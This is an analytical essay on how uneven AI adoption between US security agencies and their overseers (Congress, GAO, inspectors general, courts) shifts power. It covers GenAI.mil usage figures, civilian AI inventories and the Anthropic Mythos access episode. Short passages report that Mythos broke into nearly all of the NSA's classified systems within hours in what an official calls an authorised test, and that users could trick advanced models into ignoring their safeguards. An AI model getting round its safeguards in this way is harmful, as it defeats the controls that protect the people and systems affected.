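# Uneven AI adoption across government agencies and the balance of power inside the state

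## The division of power between security agencies and those who check them

Uneven AI adoption across government agencies means that some parts of a state take up artificial intelligence sooner than others and build it further into their work. Constitutional lawyers worry most about uneven adoption between security agencies and the bodies that check them. Security agencies are armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence services. In the United States they include the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Their overseers are legislatures, courts, auditors, inspectors general and a few specialised commissions. Civilian agencies, such as those for health, tax or technical standards, do not oversee the military, but they compete with it for money and staff and sometimes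 lose tasks to it.

An adoption gap exists when two state bodies differ in how widely and deeply they use AI in their actual work. The gap matters if it changes what one body can do without the other's agreement. A navy does not gain meaningful power by scheduling ship repairs with better software than parliament uses for its calendar. Judging whether a gap matters requires knowing what powers each side held before the software arrived.

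### What power inside a state consists of

It has four components: legal authority, money, information and discretion.

Legal authority is the right to act. In the United States, Congress creates, abolishes and reorganises departments and assigns their functions (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2026). The president also draws authority directly from the Constitution as commander in chief, and old grants of authority from Congress accumulate. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) points out that the authorisation of military force Congress passed after 11 September 2001 still supports operations on several continents.

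On paper, Congress has its firmest hold over money. No agency may spend from the Treasury without an appropriation, and Congress can fix the purpose of a sum, change its size or forbid a use. The same rule covers intelligence spending, but most of the details are secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the president must disclose only the total he requests for the national intelligence programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives that total as $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027. The committee puts its detailed decisions in a classified schedule, which has the legal status of public law although hardly any citizen can read it.

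An agency nearly always knows more than its overseer about its own work, what that work costs and what the alternatives are. This difference is called the information gap. Disputes over it go back to the 1790s, when the House of Representatives investigated the defeat of General Arthur St. Clair's army and asked the administration for its papers. George Washington and his cabinet handed them over, but reasoned that a president may withhold papers whose release would injure the public. In American practice, the executive is still expected to cooperate but keeps a right to refuse.

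Discretion is the range of decisions an agency may make without further approval. Some of it is formal, because Congress writes broad laws and leaves officials to fill in the details, but a good deal is practical. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, recalls civil servants having enormous autonomy. He attributes it mainly to the impossibility of supervising millions of employees, and less to formal authority.

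The four components depend on one another. An appropriations committee can forbid a programme only if it knows that the programme exists, and a court can enforce a limit only if someone can show that an agency crossed it. A widening information gap can therefore weaken legal and financial controls even when the formal powers behind them stay the same.

### Who checks American security agencies, and how

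In Congress, three kinds of committee oversee the security agencies. The armed services committees write the annual defence authorisation law, which sets policy and approves programmes, and the Senate's committee also questions the president's nominees for senior defence posts. The appropriations committees provide the money and can attach prohibitions to it. The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. Before then, Congress took little interest in intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018). The intelligence services must now by law keep these committees "fully and currently informed", but with due regard for protecting sources and methods, which leaves the services some discretion over what they share.

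Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses and documents, but individual members normally cannot. Members of Congress need no security clearance, though their staff do, and the executive branch maintains that it makes the final decision on whether a given member has a "need to know". The Congressional Research Service concludes that classification alone is probably not a legal ground for withholding material from Congress. In practice, Congress and the executive branch negotiate over redactions, reading rooms and closed briefings.

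Committees can also lose control of spending without any change in the law. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed putting $350 billion of defence spending into a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that can pass the Senate by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that Senator Angus King challenged the defence secretary over the plan in April 2026, saying that about a quarter of the budget would bypass the committees' ordinary process.

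The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term and, under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* provision, may obtain agency records and sue an agency that refuses. GAO has had more trouble getting records from the intelligence services. A comptroller general once said that their resistance had "greatly impeded" the office's work even for the intelligence committees, a complaint that McClanahan, an advocate of wider access for the auditors, quoted to House appropriators. Congress responded in 2010 by telling the director of national intelligence, who heads the services being audited, to write the rules for GAO's access. Under the resulting directive, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), the services generally withhold information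 within the intelligence committees' jurisdiction from GAO audits of collection, analysis, counterintelligence or intelligence funding. They may not issue blanket refusals, and they must put any denial in writing.

Inspectors general work inside agencies but report to both the agency's head and Congress. There are more than 70 of them, and they can demand records, subpoena outsiders and publish findings, but they cannot order anyone to fix problems. The Inspector General Act, as published by HUD OIG (the housing department's inspectorate), generally bars an agency's head from stopping an audit. The rule has exceptions for eight agency heads, including the secretary of defense, the director of the CIA and the director of national intelligence. Under section 408 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the defense secretary may halt an inquiry that needs access to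 operational plans or intelligence matters if he judges this necessary for national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to notify Congress, and the secretary has another 30 to give his reasons. The president can also dismiss most of the important inspectors general, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. In 2025 President Trump removed a number of them without notice.

Ordinary federal courts can declare a security agency's conduct unlawful and order it to stop, and they have done so in some cases, including the Supreme Court's rulings on detainees after 2001. But a plaintiff needs evidence of harm, which is hard to get when the harm is secret. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case, and judges tend to defer on military questions.

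Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to deal with one part of that problem, wiretaps that must be kept secret from their targets. Eleven federal district judges serve on it part-time, for seven years at most, and by the court's own account the government is usually the only party before it. For surveillance of a particular person in the United States, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers foreigners abroad, the court reviews the agencies' general procedures but does not rule on individual targets, and there were nearly 300,000 of them in 2024. The judges can refuse an application, change its terms, or appoint outside lawyers and technologists to argue or advise.

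Britain divides oversight of its security agencies among Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, the National Audit Office and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose judges must approve the most intrusive warrants. In the Netherlands, an independent commission called the TIB rules on intrusive surveillance powers before the services use them, and the CTIVD reviews the services' conduct afterward.

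Nearly all of these bodies get their information from the agency they are checking, or from someone inside it who talks. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided oversight into "police patrols", where legislators look for problems themselves, and "fire alarms", where citizens and interest groups report problems to them. Fire alarms take legislators little effort and work well for a bad farm subsidy, but few outsiders can raise one about a classified programme. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) observe in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that My Lai, Abu Ghraib and the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed came to light because employees spoke up.

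### Having AI, using it and rebuilding work around it

Officials and journalists often run together three quite different things when they describe an agency as having "adopted" AI.

Access means that staff may lawfully open a capable model on the network where they do their work. Intelligence analysts need it on a classified network, so a licence for the office laptop does not count. Use means that staff do open the model, for a meaningful share of their tasks. The gap between access and use can be large. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, counts 3,611 AI uses in the federal government's inventory in April 2026, of which agencies had put only 1,818 into operation or a pilot. The inventory rules do not cover national security systems, a legal category of military and intelligence computers with separate rules.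 *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) notes that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 required security agencies to keep lists of their own high-impact systems but did not provide for publishing them. Outsiders comparing the two sides therefore have only scattered information about the security agencies, with no public list like the one for the other side.

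Redesign means that an agency has changed its staffing, procedures or chain of approval so that staff can no longer do the work without the model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) gives an example. When the United States struck Iran in March 2026, its regional military headquarters, Central Command, was by several accounts still relying on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, inside a targeting and analysis platform called Maven. The government had already banned Claude across its agencies, but the model kept processing targets because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove.

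That case shows why an analysis of power should keep the stages separate. A survey of licences would give the same score to a legislature whose staff draft letters with a chatbot and a command that selects targets through one. Redesign is also hard to reverse, both for an overseer and, in this case, for the government's own leadership. It can make the agency dependent on its supplier, so the agency may lose some discretion as well as gain it.

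### Three positions on what faster adoption does

One position is that faster AI adoption by security agencies shifts power to them. The best-known version is from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, who set it out in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and later in a book. Secrecy already hides much of what security agencies do, and the people using AI systems often cannot trace how those systems reached a recommendation. A committee that gains access to classified material may then find that nobody at the agency can explain the decision either. Patel, reviewing the book, adds that legislators may not learn that an AI tool shaped an intelligence report or a failed strike, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. O'Keefe and colleagues give a reason that would hold even without secrecy. The executive can act as one body and has more tasks to automate,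 while Congress consists of hundreds of rivals who seldom agree on their institution's goals.

These arguments are structural, and their proponents are fairly open about that. O'Keefe and his co-authors call theirs a hypothesis and acknowledge that AI had not transformed the executive branch by May 2026. Most of the argument also concerns the power of the executive as a whole relative to Congress and the courts, so it does not follow that a defence ministry gains power relative to the finance ministry or the president.

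A second position is that the agencies do not gain an advantage, and it has two versions that are in some tension. The first is that law and budgets still constrain the agencies. Better models give an agency no new statutory power, it still needs an appropriation, and Congress can forbid a use of AI with one sentence in a spending bill. This is formally correct, but how reassuring it is depends on whether Congress knows enough about what the agencies are doing to write that sentence, and on whether their money still comes through the committees that would write it.

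In the other version, power also shifts, but upward to the head of government. If agencies owe much of their autonomy to being hard to control in practice, a technology that lets one office read every memo and check it against the president's known preferences would end that autonomy. Rozenshtein cites an early and crude example from 2025, when the Trump administration's cost-cutting team used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email about resigning. The stakes are higher for armed forces. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats that ability as one of the things that keep governments answerable to people. Automation would weaken it. On this view, generals may end up with better intelligence but less say, while the executive as a whole still grows stronger relative to Congress.

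A scenario in Rozenshtein's own lecture complicates the claim. He imagines an automated cyber operation that detects an intrusion at 3:47 in the morning and disrupts a foreign military's networks within three minutes, under authority that officials delegated in advance. A duty officer hears of it at 3:51 and the president at breakfast. It is not obvious that the president gained power in this case. Who gains power seems to depend on who writes the delegated rules and who can later check how the system applied them, and it could well differ between a cyber command and a personnel office.

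The remaining position is that AI can help overseers as much as it helps the agencies they oversee. Deciding what to read is a large part of an overseer's job, so a small staff with millions of pages to review should benefit greatly from AI that can read them. O'Keefe and colleagues go further, raising as research questions whether government systems could send updates to designated committees, answer congressional subpoenas automatically, or be checked by an AI auditor that doesn't reveal secrets. Patel doubts that members of Congress and their staffs have the expertise to evaluate such material even if they receive it, and Rozenshtein adds that legislators who understand AI well may still defer to the president.

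A more basic obstacle is that a model cannot analyse records its owner never receives. This position therefore depends on direct system access, which is an overseer's right and technical ability to query an agency's systems and logs without relying on the agency's reports. The Pentagon's inspector general has a statutory claim to something close to that, but the secretary of defense can suspend it for intelligence and operational plans, where it would matter most.

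## Which parts of government use AI most, and why

The Pentagon counts people who have opened a chatbot, while civilian agencies count projects, so their figures can't be compared directly. For Congress and the courts, there is little data beyond licence numbers and a survey.

### Counting users at the Pentagon

GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's portal to commercial chatbots for service members, civilian staff and contractors. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for unclassified work only. After two months, the department reported more than a million unique users (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). On 12 June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, put the number at 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). At the start of July it was almost 1.7 million (Kelley,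 *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). In late September an official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

These officials do not define "user" consistently. Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day". *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) accordingly reported 1.5 million daily users. At about the same time, the Department of War used weaker wording on its own website, saying that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform in its first six months. That cumulative count includes people who logged in only once as well as those who use the platform all day.

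The department's statement also reports "tens of millions" of prompts over those six months, which is too few for the daily figure to be right. Ninety million prompts from 1.6 million people is about two per person per week, and twenty million is about one per fortnight. If 1.5 million people had each typed a single prompt every working day, they would have produced 30 million in one month.

In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave a more believable number. He said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Half a million is one in six personnel and a third of Michael's figure.

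The claim of 2 million users in one week came within two days of Mazol's speech and conflicts with his total of 1.7 million, because a weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the tool. Mazol's total was probably out of date. The department had been giving that figure since July, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeated it on 1 September in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Alternatively, the two officials may have been counting different things. The starting point is also uncertain. Michael dated the department's earlier 80,000 AI users to December 2025, but Mazol dated them to the start of Trump's second term, eleven months earlier, when staff had only in-house models from places like the Air Force's research laboratory.

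Even on the lowest reading, half a million Pentagon staff began using a new tool daily in under a year. But most of what they do with it is office work. Michael's examples were writing a job description and drafting one of the department's annual reports to Congress, which he said would take five hours with AI instead of 200. The second example matters for the balance of power because congressional committees rely on those reports. Faster drafting is fine if the contents are right, but Constantin noted in June that the Pentagon had published no error rates for the platform. By then, some 50,000 people, about 3% of users, had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list.

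Staff have also built "agents", versions of a model set up to carry out a particular task. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, put the number at more than 100,000 in July, though the department had already claimed hundreds of thousands on its website. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that his office was still working out how to integrate agents and map the workflows they belong to. GenAI.mil has given Pentagon staff very wide access to AI, and use is fairly wide, but the redesign of workflows is only beginning.

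Redesign has gone further in Maven, the targeting platform. Harper reported in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it. Michael maintained in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that the software helps commanders decide when to strike based on the weather and the position of friendly forces. So the deeper part of military adoption has far fewer users and much less public documentation than the shallower part, which GenAI.mil's huge user count describes.

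### The civilian inventory

The fullest analysis of AI use in civilian agencies is *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (April 2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings. It draws on the AI inventories that agencies must publish each year and on interviews with technologists at eight agencies. The 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 uses from 41 agencies, up 69% from 2024 and five times the 2023 total.

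Thirteen large agencies, those with more than 15,000 employees, accounted for 76% of the listed uses, and five of them for over half. Large agencies listed 211 uses on average, midsize ones 48 and small ones five. The eleven small agencies that took part listed 60 in total. The big departments use AI for serious work. At the Justice Department, 170 uses support law enforcement, and at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 166 involve health and medical services.

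Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of these uses were at the pilot stage or earlier. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the system's output is the main basis for a consequential decision about people or safety. They must give the president's budget office details of testing, impact assessments, monitoring and ways to appeal for each one. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of that information.

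Which AI uses count as risky depends on the definition. The Biden administration's definition covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. When the Trump administration adopted a stricter test, whether the system is the "principal basis" for the outcome, agencies moved 32 uses out of the risky group. Nine were at the Justice Department, including software that helps triage threats reported to FBI field offices.

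An inventory entry can be a chatbot for a whole department or a statistics package in one laboratory. Some offices listed ordinary programming languages such as R, and others listed the same tool several times. Agencies left out the AI work of the administration's cost-cutting team. The inventory also excludes national security uses, and the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report anything. Brookings' figures therefore cover only civilian uses and can't show that civilian agencies are behind the national security side. They do show how slowly civilian projects move from trial to operation. Civilian staff have chatbots too, including the State Department's StateChat and a shared government platform called USAi, but the inventory counts tools and doesn't record how many people use them.

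### Congress and the courts

The inventory omits Congress and the judiciary because the budget office directs only executive agencies. In September 2025 the House of Representatives announced that it would give as many as 6,000 staff access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant for a year. Because that figure counts licences, it is best compared with the Pentagon's 3 million eligible people rather than its half a million daily users.

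Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges and reported in 2026 that roughly 60% of the 112 who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. About a fifth of respondents used one weekly or daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could well be lower. In October 2025, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to help draft error-filled rulings, which the judges had since withdrawn.

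If the survey is roughly right, the typical judge is not far behind the typical Pentagon employee in casual chatbot use. The Pentagon differs in scale and organisation. It has a single platform, a training programme, a budget line and officials whose job is to increase use, while a judge's chambers, like most congressional offices, is a handful of people who decide for themselves.

### One model, two cyber agencies

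In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The events that followed are a useful test of whether security agencies get AI first. The model had obvious uses for both the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants.

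Axios' *Scoop* of 19 April reported, from two unnamed sources, that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had moved in February to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk". That move followed a dispute over limits on military use, and the two sides were in court. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, but other organisations with access mostly scanned their own networks for weaknesses. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which drew on the New York Times, reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement.

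CISA had no access to Mythos, as Axios' *Scoop* of 21 April reported, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. Among other civilian bodies, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing Mythos, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. Britain's intelligence services said they had access through the AI Security Institute, which is part of the civilian science ministry.

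Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 29 April that White House staff were drafting guidance to let agencies adopt Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's designation. On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders still lacked clear direction on how to get and use Mythos. A week later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA had received full access around 10 June, while the guidance was still missing. CISA was at least seven weeks behind the NSA.

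Parts of the NSA almost immediately began losing access. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to vetted groups, along with a more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5, for wider use. Amazon and other companies warned that users could trick Anthropic's most advanced models into ignoring their safeguards. Around 12 June the administration put export controls on the models, and Anthropic shut them down. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts then learned they would lose Mythos 5, though one of its two sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. For a short time, CISA had Mythos Preview while parts of the NSA were losing its replacement.

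The controls did not last long. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) lists the NSA among the users affected by the original order. By 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 7 July Stanciuc reported that CISA was using Mythos to search government software for bugs (*US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, 2026).

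The security agency got access first, by a couple of months, through a place on a private company's list and a White House decision. The White House then ordered part of that access removed. This fits the argument, made by Rozenshtein among others, that AI may strengthen the president's office more than the agencies under it. But this is one episode involving one unusually sensitive model, and ordinary office chatbots have spread through the Pentagon without similar disruption.

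The episode also shows the information gap that overseers face. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June that the NSA's director had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An anonymous American official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test internal networks. The two accounts may well be compatible, since authorised testers can also break in within hours. But even Warner, whose committee has the best access to secrets in Congress, learned of the test from a conversation, and the official then publicly disputed his understanding of it.

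### Separate rules for security agencies

Civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued in April 2025. It sets their current duties for high-impact AI systems and keeps the chief AI officers and annual inventories that earlier administrations introduced. It does not cover national security systems.

The European Union's AI Act similarly does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its owner, so it covers a contractor's targeting software as well as an army's own. If the army lends a system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act then applies. The legal reason for the exemption is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so any limits on a European intelligence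 service's AI have to come from its own country's parliament and courts.

American security agencies had their own AI rules. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, came with a framework that required risk assessments for high-impact systems and banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights or taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with a new memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the framework and its bans.

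NSPM-11 is above all an instruction to go faster. Security agencies must identify missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Within 120 days, by early October, they were to have rewritten their purchasing procedures so that they could bring in new models quickly from several suppliers. Other provisions order a plan for secure computing facilities, a test range, a training curriculum and the use of special hiring and pay powers. (The memorandum also restricts what suppliers may do, a separate matter that belongs with the contract disputes.)

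Its one-paragraph accountability provision bars security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and requires their use of AI to be consistent with the Constitution and privacy law. Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for compliance at every level.

One obvious objection to that paragraph is that it adds little. The law already prohibited unlawful surveillance, whereas the old framework banned particular uses whatever an agency's lawyers thought. Another is that responsibility runs entirely up the chain of command. The memorandum gives no task to Congress, inspectors general or the courts, and its last clause, standard in such documents, prevents anyone from suing to enforce it. The agencies send their testing methods and risk strategy to the president's advisers for review, and these may then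 be published.

NSPM-11 also orders a fuller policy. It gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security standards for national security computer systems, 90 days, until 3 September, to write governance rules with reporting requirements. The rules were to be as consistent as possible with those for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Depending on how strict they are, they could restore much of what NSM-25 required or leave the whole subject to each agency's discretion. A classified annex was due on the same date, so the public rules may be incomplete.

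The government has a serious case for adopting AI quickly. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that kept good tools from soldiers while rival states built military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Graham reported that Stanley, asked about calls to slow AI development, said "unilateral disarmament" was the wrong approach. The Mythos exercise supports the case better than either statement. If a model can find a way into classified networks in hours, an agency that waits a year for permission to use it leaves those weaknesses open to attackers. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier AI could change cyber threats within months.

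That is a good argument for adopting AI quickly, but not for putting security agencies first. Power companies and banks, which look to CISA for help, have vulnerabilities too. The argument also doesn't explain why faster adoption should come with lighter external review, since an inspector general can read the logs afterwards without slowing down the analyst.

Separate rules probably explain less of the gap than they seem to. People use GenAI.mil mostly for writing and summarising, which the extra duties for high-impact systems would hardly have affected. Civilian agencies have those duties and have put high-impact systems into operation anyway, mostly without completing the paperwork, so the rules can't be holding them back much. Separate rules may matter more for systems like Maven, where a public impact assessment would be a real burden. Their clearest effect is on what outsiders can see.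 A researcher can find out that the Justice Department reclassified nine law-enforcement tools, but has no way to get the same information about the NSA.

### Size, money and staff

Another explanation is size. Among civilian agencies, where secrecy and special rules play little part, the large ones list over 40 times as many uses as the small ones. Large agencies can spread the cost of a contract, a security review and a few engineers over tens of thousands of staff. The Defense Department, with about 3 million people, is far larger than any civilian agency, so one would expect it to lead whatever its mission. Most overseers are small, so on this account much of the gap between a defence ministry and a parliamentary committee would exist for any expensive new technology.

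Funding widens the gap between the military and civilian agencies. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion for "AI Arsenal", a plan to buy AI supercomputers and modernise the infrastructure that runs them. The nearest thing civilian agencies have to a shared fund is the Technology Modernization Fund, which received $1 billion from Congress in the 2021 pandemic relief law and has paid for more than 60 projects. About $51 million of its money went to projects connected with AI. The Pentagon's request is several hundred times larger, though the comparison is rough because one figure is a request and the other is money awarded, and because the military wants computers for simulating weapons as well as for chatbots.

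Funding conditions differ as well. Agencies that take money from the fund generally have to repay it from later savings or appropriations, which deters managers who can't predict either. Congress also recently let the fund's authority lapse for two months. Ordinary budgets suit AI little better, because an agency starts planning a year and a half before the money arrives, and by then the model it had in mind is obsolete. The Pentagon plans on the same calendar but has more money it can reallocate.

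While the NSA was trying out Mythos, CISA was shrinking. It had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The acting director told legislators in April that his resources were "more limited than I would like", though by late May he told staff that the agency planned to hire again. Nobody has shown that the cuts delayed CISA's access to Mythos, but they would limit what the agency could do with the model once it arrived.

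Civilian agencies are generally short of people with AI skills. Brookings found that of some 56,000 federal technical jobs advertised since 2016, only about 1,600, just under 3%, mentioned AI skills. The number rose to 318 in 2024, during a hiring drive, but the government has posted only 160 such full-time jobs since the start of 2025. The 2025 workforce cuts fell hardest on probationary employees, who are easiest to dismiss, and many of the newly hired AI specialists were on probation. How many left is unknown. NSPM-11's hiring provisions, which include a reserve of outside AI experts the government can call on, are mainly for national security work.

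Leadership is harder to measure, but people in both the civilian agencies and the Pentagon mention it. Technologists told Brookings that civilian pilots succeeded where a supervisor explicitly allowed staff to experiment, and that a White House directive helped them justify it. Without that support, staff chose the safe option. Some civilian employees may also have had a reason to adopt AI slowly, because the administration had openly tied it to job cuts. At the Pentagon, Michael recalled that the rules on AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that". The Pentagon can also give 3 million people one portal and tell them to use it, which is an advantage over 41 separate agencies and a bigger one over Congress, whose 535 members have separate offices.

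### Why classified work lags behind

Within the security agencies the gap partly reverses, because commercial AI has been hardest to introduce into the most secret work. An office can start using a model on the open internet in an afternoon, but a model for secret work has to run on a cloud that is physically cut off from other networks. Michael argued for AI Arsenal on the grounds that commercial data centres cannot do this job for the military.

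Approval takes time even for unclassified use. The department announced its partnership with OpenAI around early February, about two months after GenAI.mil opened. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave the expected date. ChatGPT reached the portal on 31 August, "after months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). By then the public had been using it for nearly four years. Civilian agencies face comparable delays because they must authorise each system after a security assessment, and a major change to the software can start the process again. A law meant to limit official form-filling can add six to nine months when an agency wants to survey users.

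Classified networks are further behind. In late September Mazol still described frontier models on the department's secret and top-secret networks as a future step in the general rollout, although Central Command's use of Claude in Maven shows that individual models had reached those networks earlier. The shortage of chips is a serious constraint. According to The Decoder, intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest processors to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones. That reportedly made Mythos the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks, and it may explain better than any policy why the White House tolerated Anthropic as a supplier while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

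NSPM-11 aims to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to national security staff and the better tools available to the public. An NSA analyst may well have had better AI at home than at the office for much of 2026, unless he was one of the few with Mythos. In September, Stanley said "That scares me" of companies putting AI into everything, because neither the Pentagon nor industry had enough computing power. He wanted the department to start choosing smaller models where they were good enough.

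## How better information gives an agency more discretion and money

If the Pentagon gets the computing power it wants, its analysts and managers will know a good deal more about their work, while the committees that oversee them may know no more than before. Political scientists and economists have studied this kind of imbalance for about a century. Most accept that a better-informed agency gets to decide more, and some argue that it also gets more money. They disagree about how much a legislature can do to prevent this and about when it should want to.

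### Weber's experts and amateurs

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of how knowledge gives officials power in his essay on bureaucracy. He thought a trained official nearly always has the upper hand over the politician in charge, because the official is an expert and the politician knows the subject only in outline. Weber thought it hardly mattered whether the official answered to a parliament, a president or a king. He gave the example of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose officials ignored his decrees against serfdom because they saw them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

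Officials protect this advantage with secrecy, and Weber regarded the official secret as bureaucracy's own invention. He accepted that armies must hide their most important measures, and more of them as war becomes more technical. But he thought officials kept secrets far beyond that need, because an ignorant parliament is a weak one, and that they would fight any attempt by a parliament to learn the facts from its own experts or from interest groups. He made one exception to the official's superiority. Businessmen know their own trade better than any ministry does, because they live by it. (AI companies are in that position today.)

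Weber did not explain why a legislature that understands all this would keep delegating decisions to agencies. Later theorists tried to, and they kept his premise that agencies have better access to information. Tai (2025) finds that nobody seems to have seriously challenged the idea that politicians rely on agencies for this reason.

### When a legislature hands over a decision

Congress writes some laws in detail and leaves others for agencies to fill in. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Asymmetric Information, Delegation, and the Structure of Policy-Making*, explain the difference as a trade-off. An agency's expertise can produce better-informed policy, but the agency will use that expertise to pursue its own aims.

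In a simple version of the argument, a legislature decides how large a cyber defence force to pay for. The right size depends on how dangerous the country's enemies are, which nobody knows exactly. L is the variance of the legislature's error, meaning the average squared distance between its best guess and the truth. A is the same quantity for the agency, and b is how much larger a force the agency would want than the legislature even if both knew all the facts. Both sides judge a mistake by the square of its size, so a miss of two units counts four times as much as a miss of one.

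If the legislature decides for itself, its average loss is L. If it lets the agency decide, the agency aims at a point b away from the legislature's target and then misses by its own error, so the legislature's average loss is b² + A. The legislature does better by delegating whenever

b² < L − A.

If L is 4 and A is 3, the difference is 1, so the legislature will delegate to an agency whose aims differ from its own by up to 1. If the agency then adopts AI and cuts its variance, A, from 3 to 1 while L stays at 4, the difference rises to 3 and the limit to √3, about 1.73. The legislature will now delegate to an agency at a distance of 1.5, which it would not have done before, although nobody's aims have changed. If the legislature then adopts its own tools and cuts L to 2, the limit returns to 1.

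At a distance of 1.5, the legislature has good reason to hand over the decision, because doing so cuts its average loss from 4 to 3.25. The agency gains far more. Its average loss drops from 6.25 to 1, because it now gets the policy it wanted with fewer mistakes. An agency whose aims were already close to the legislature's, say at 0.5, would have had the decision all along, and its AI gives the legislature better policy. The legislature benefits in both cases, so an increase in an agency's discretion is not necessarily a defeat for the legislature.

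An agency can also win discretion by withholding information from the legislature, as Weber feared, because the condition depends only on the difference between L and A. If the agency's variance stays at 3 and the legislature's rises from 4 to 6, perhaps because the agency has stopped sending useful reports, the limit also rises to 1.73. The agency at 1.5 gets the decision again, but this time the legislature's average loss is 5.25, which is worse than the 4 it started with. The amount of authority an agency holds is therefore weak evidence of whether the legislature has benefited, and an observer would also need to know how the gap between L and A opened.

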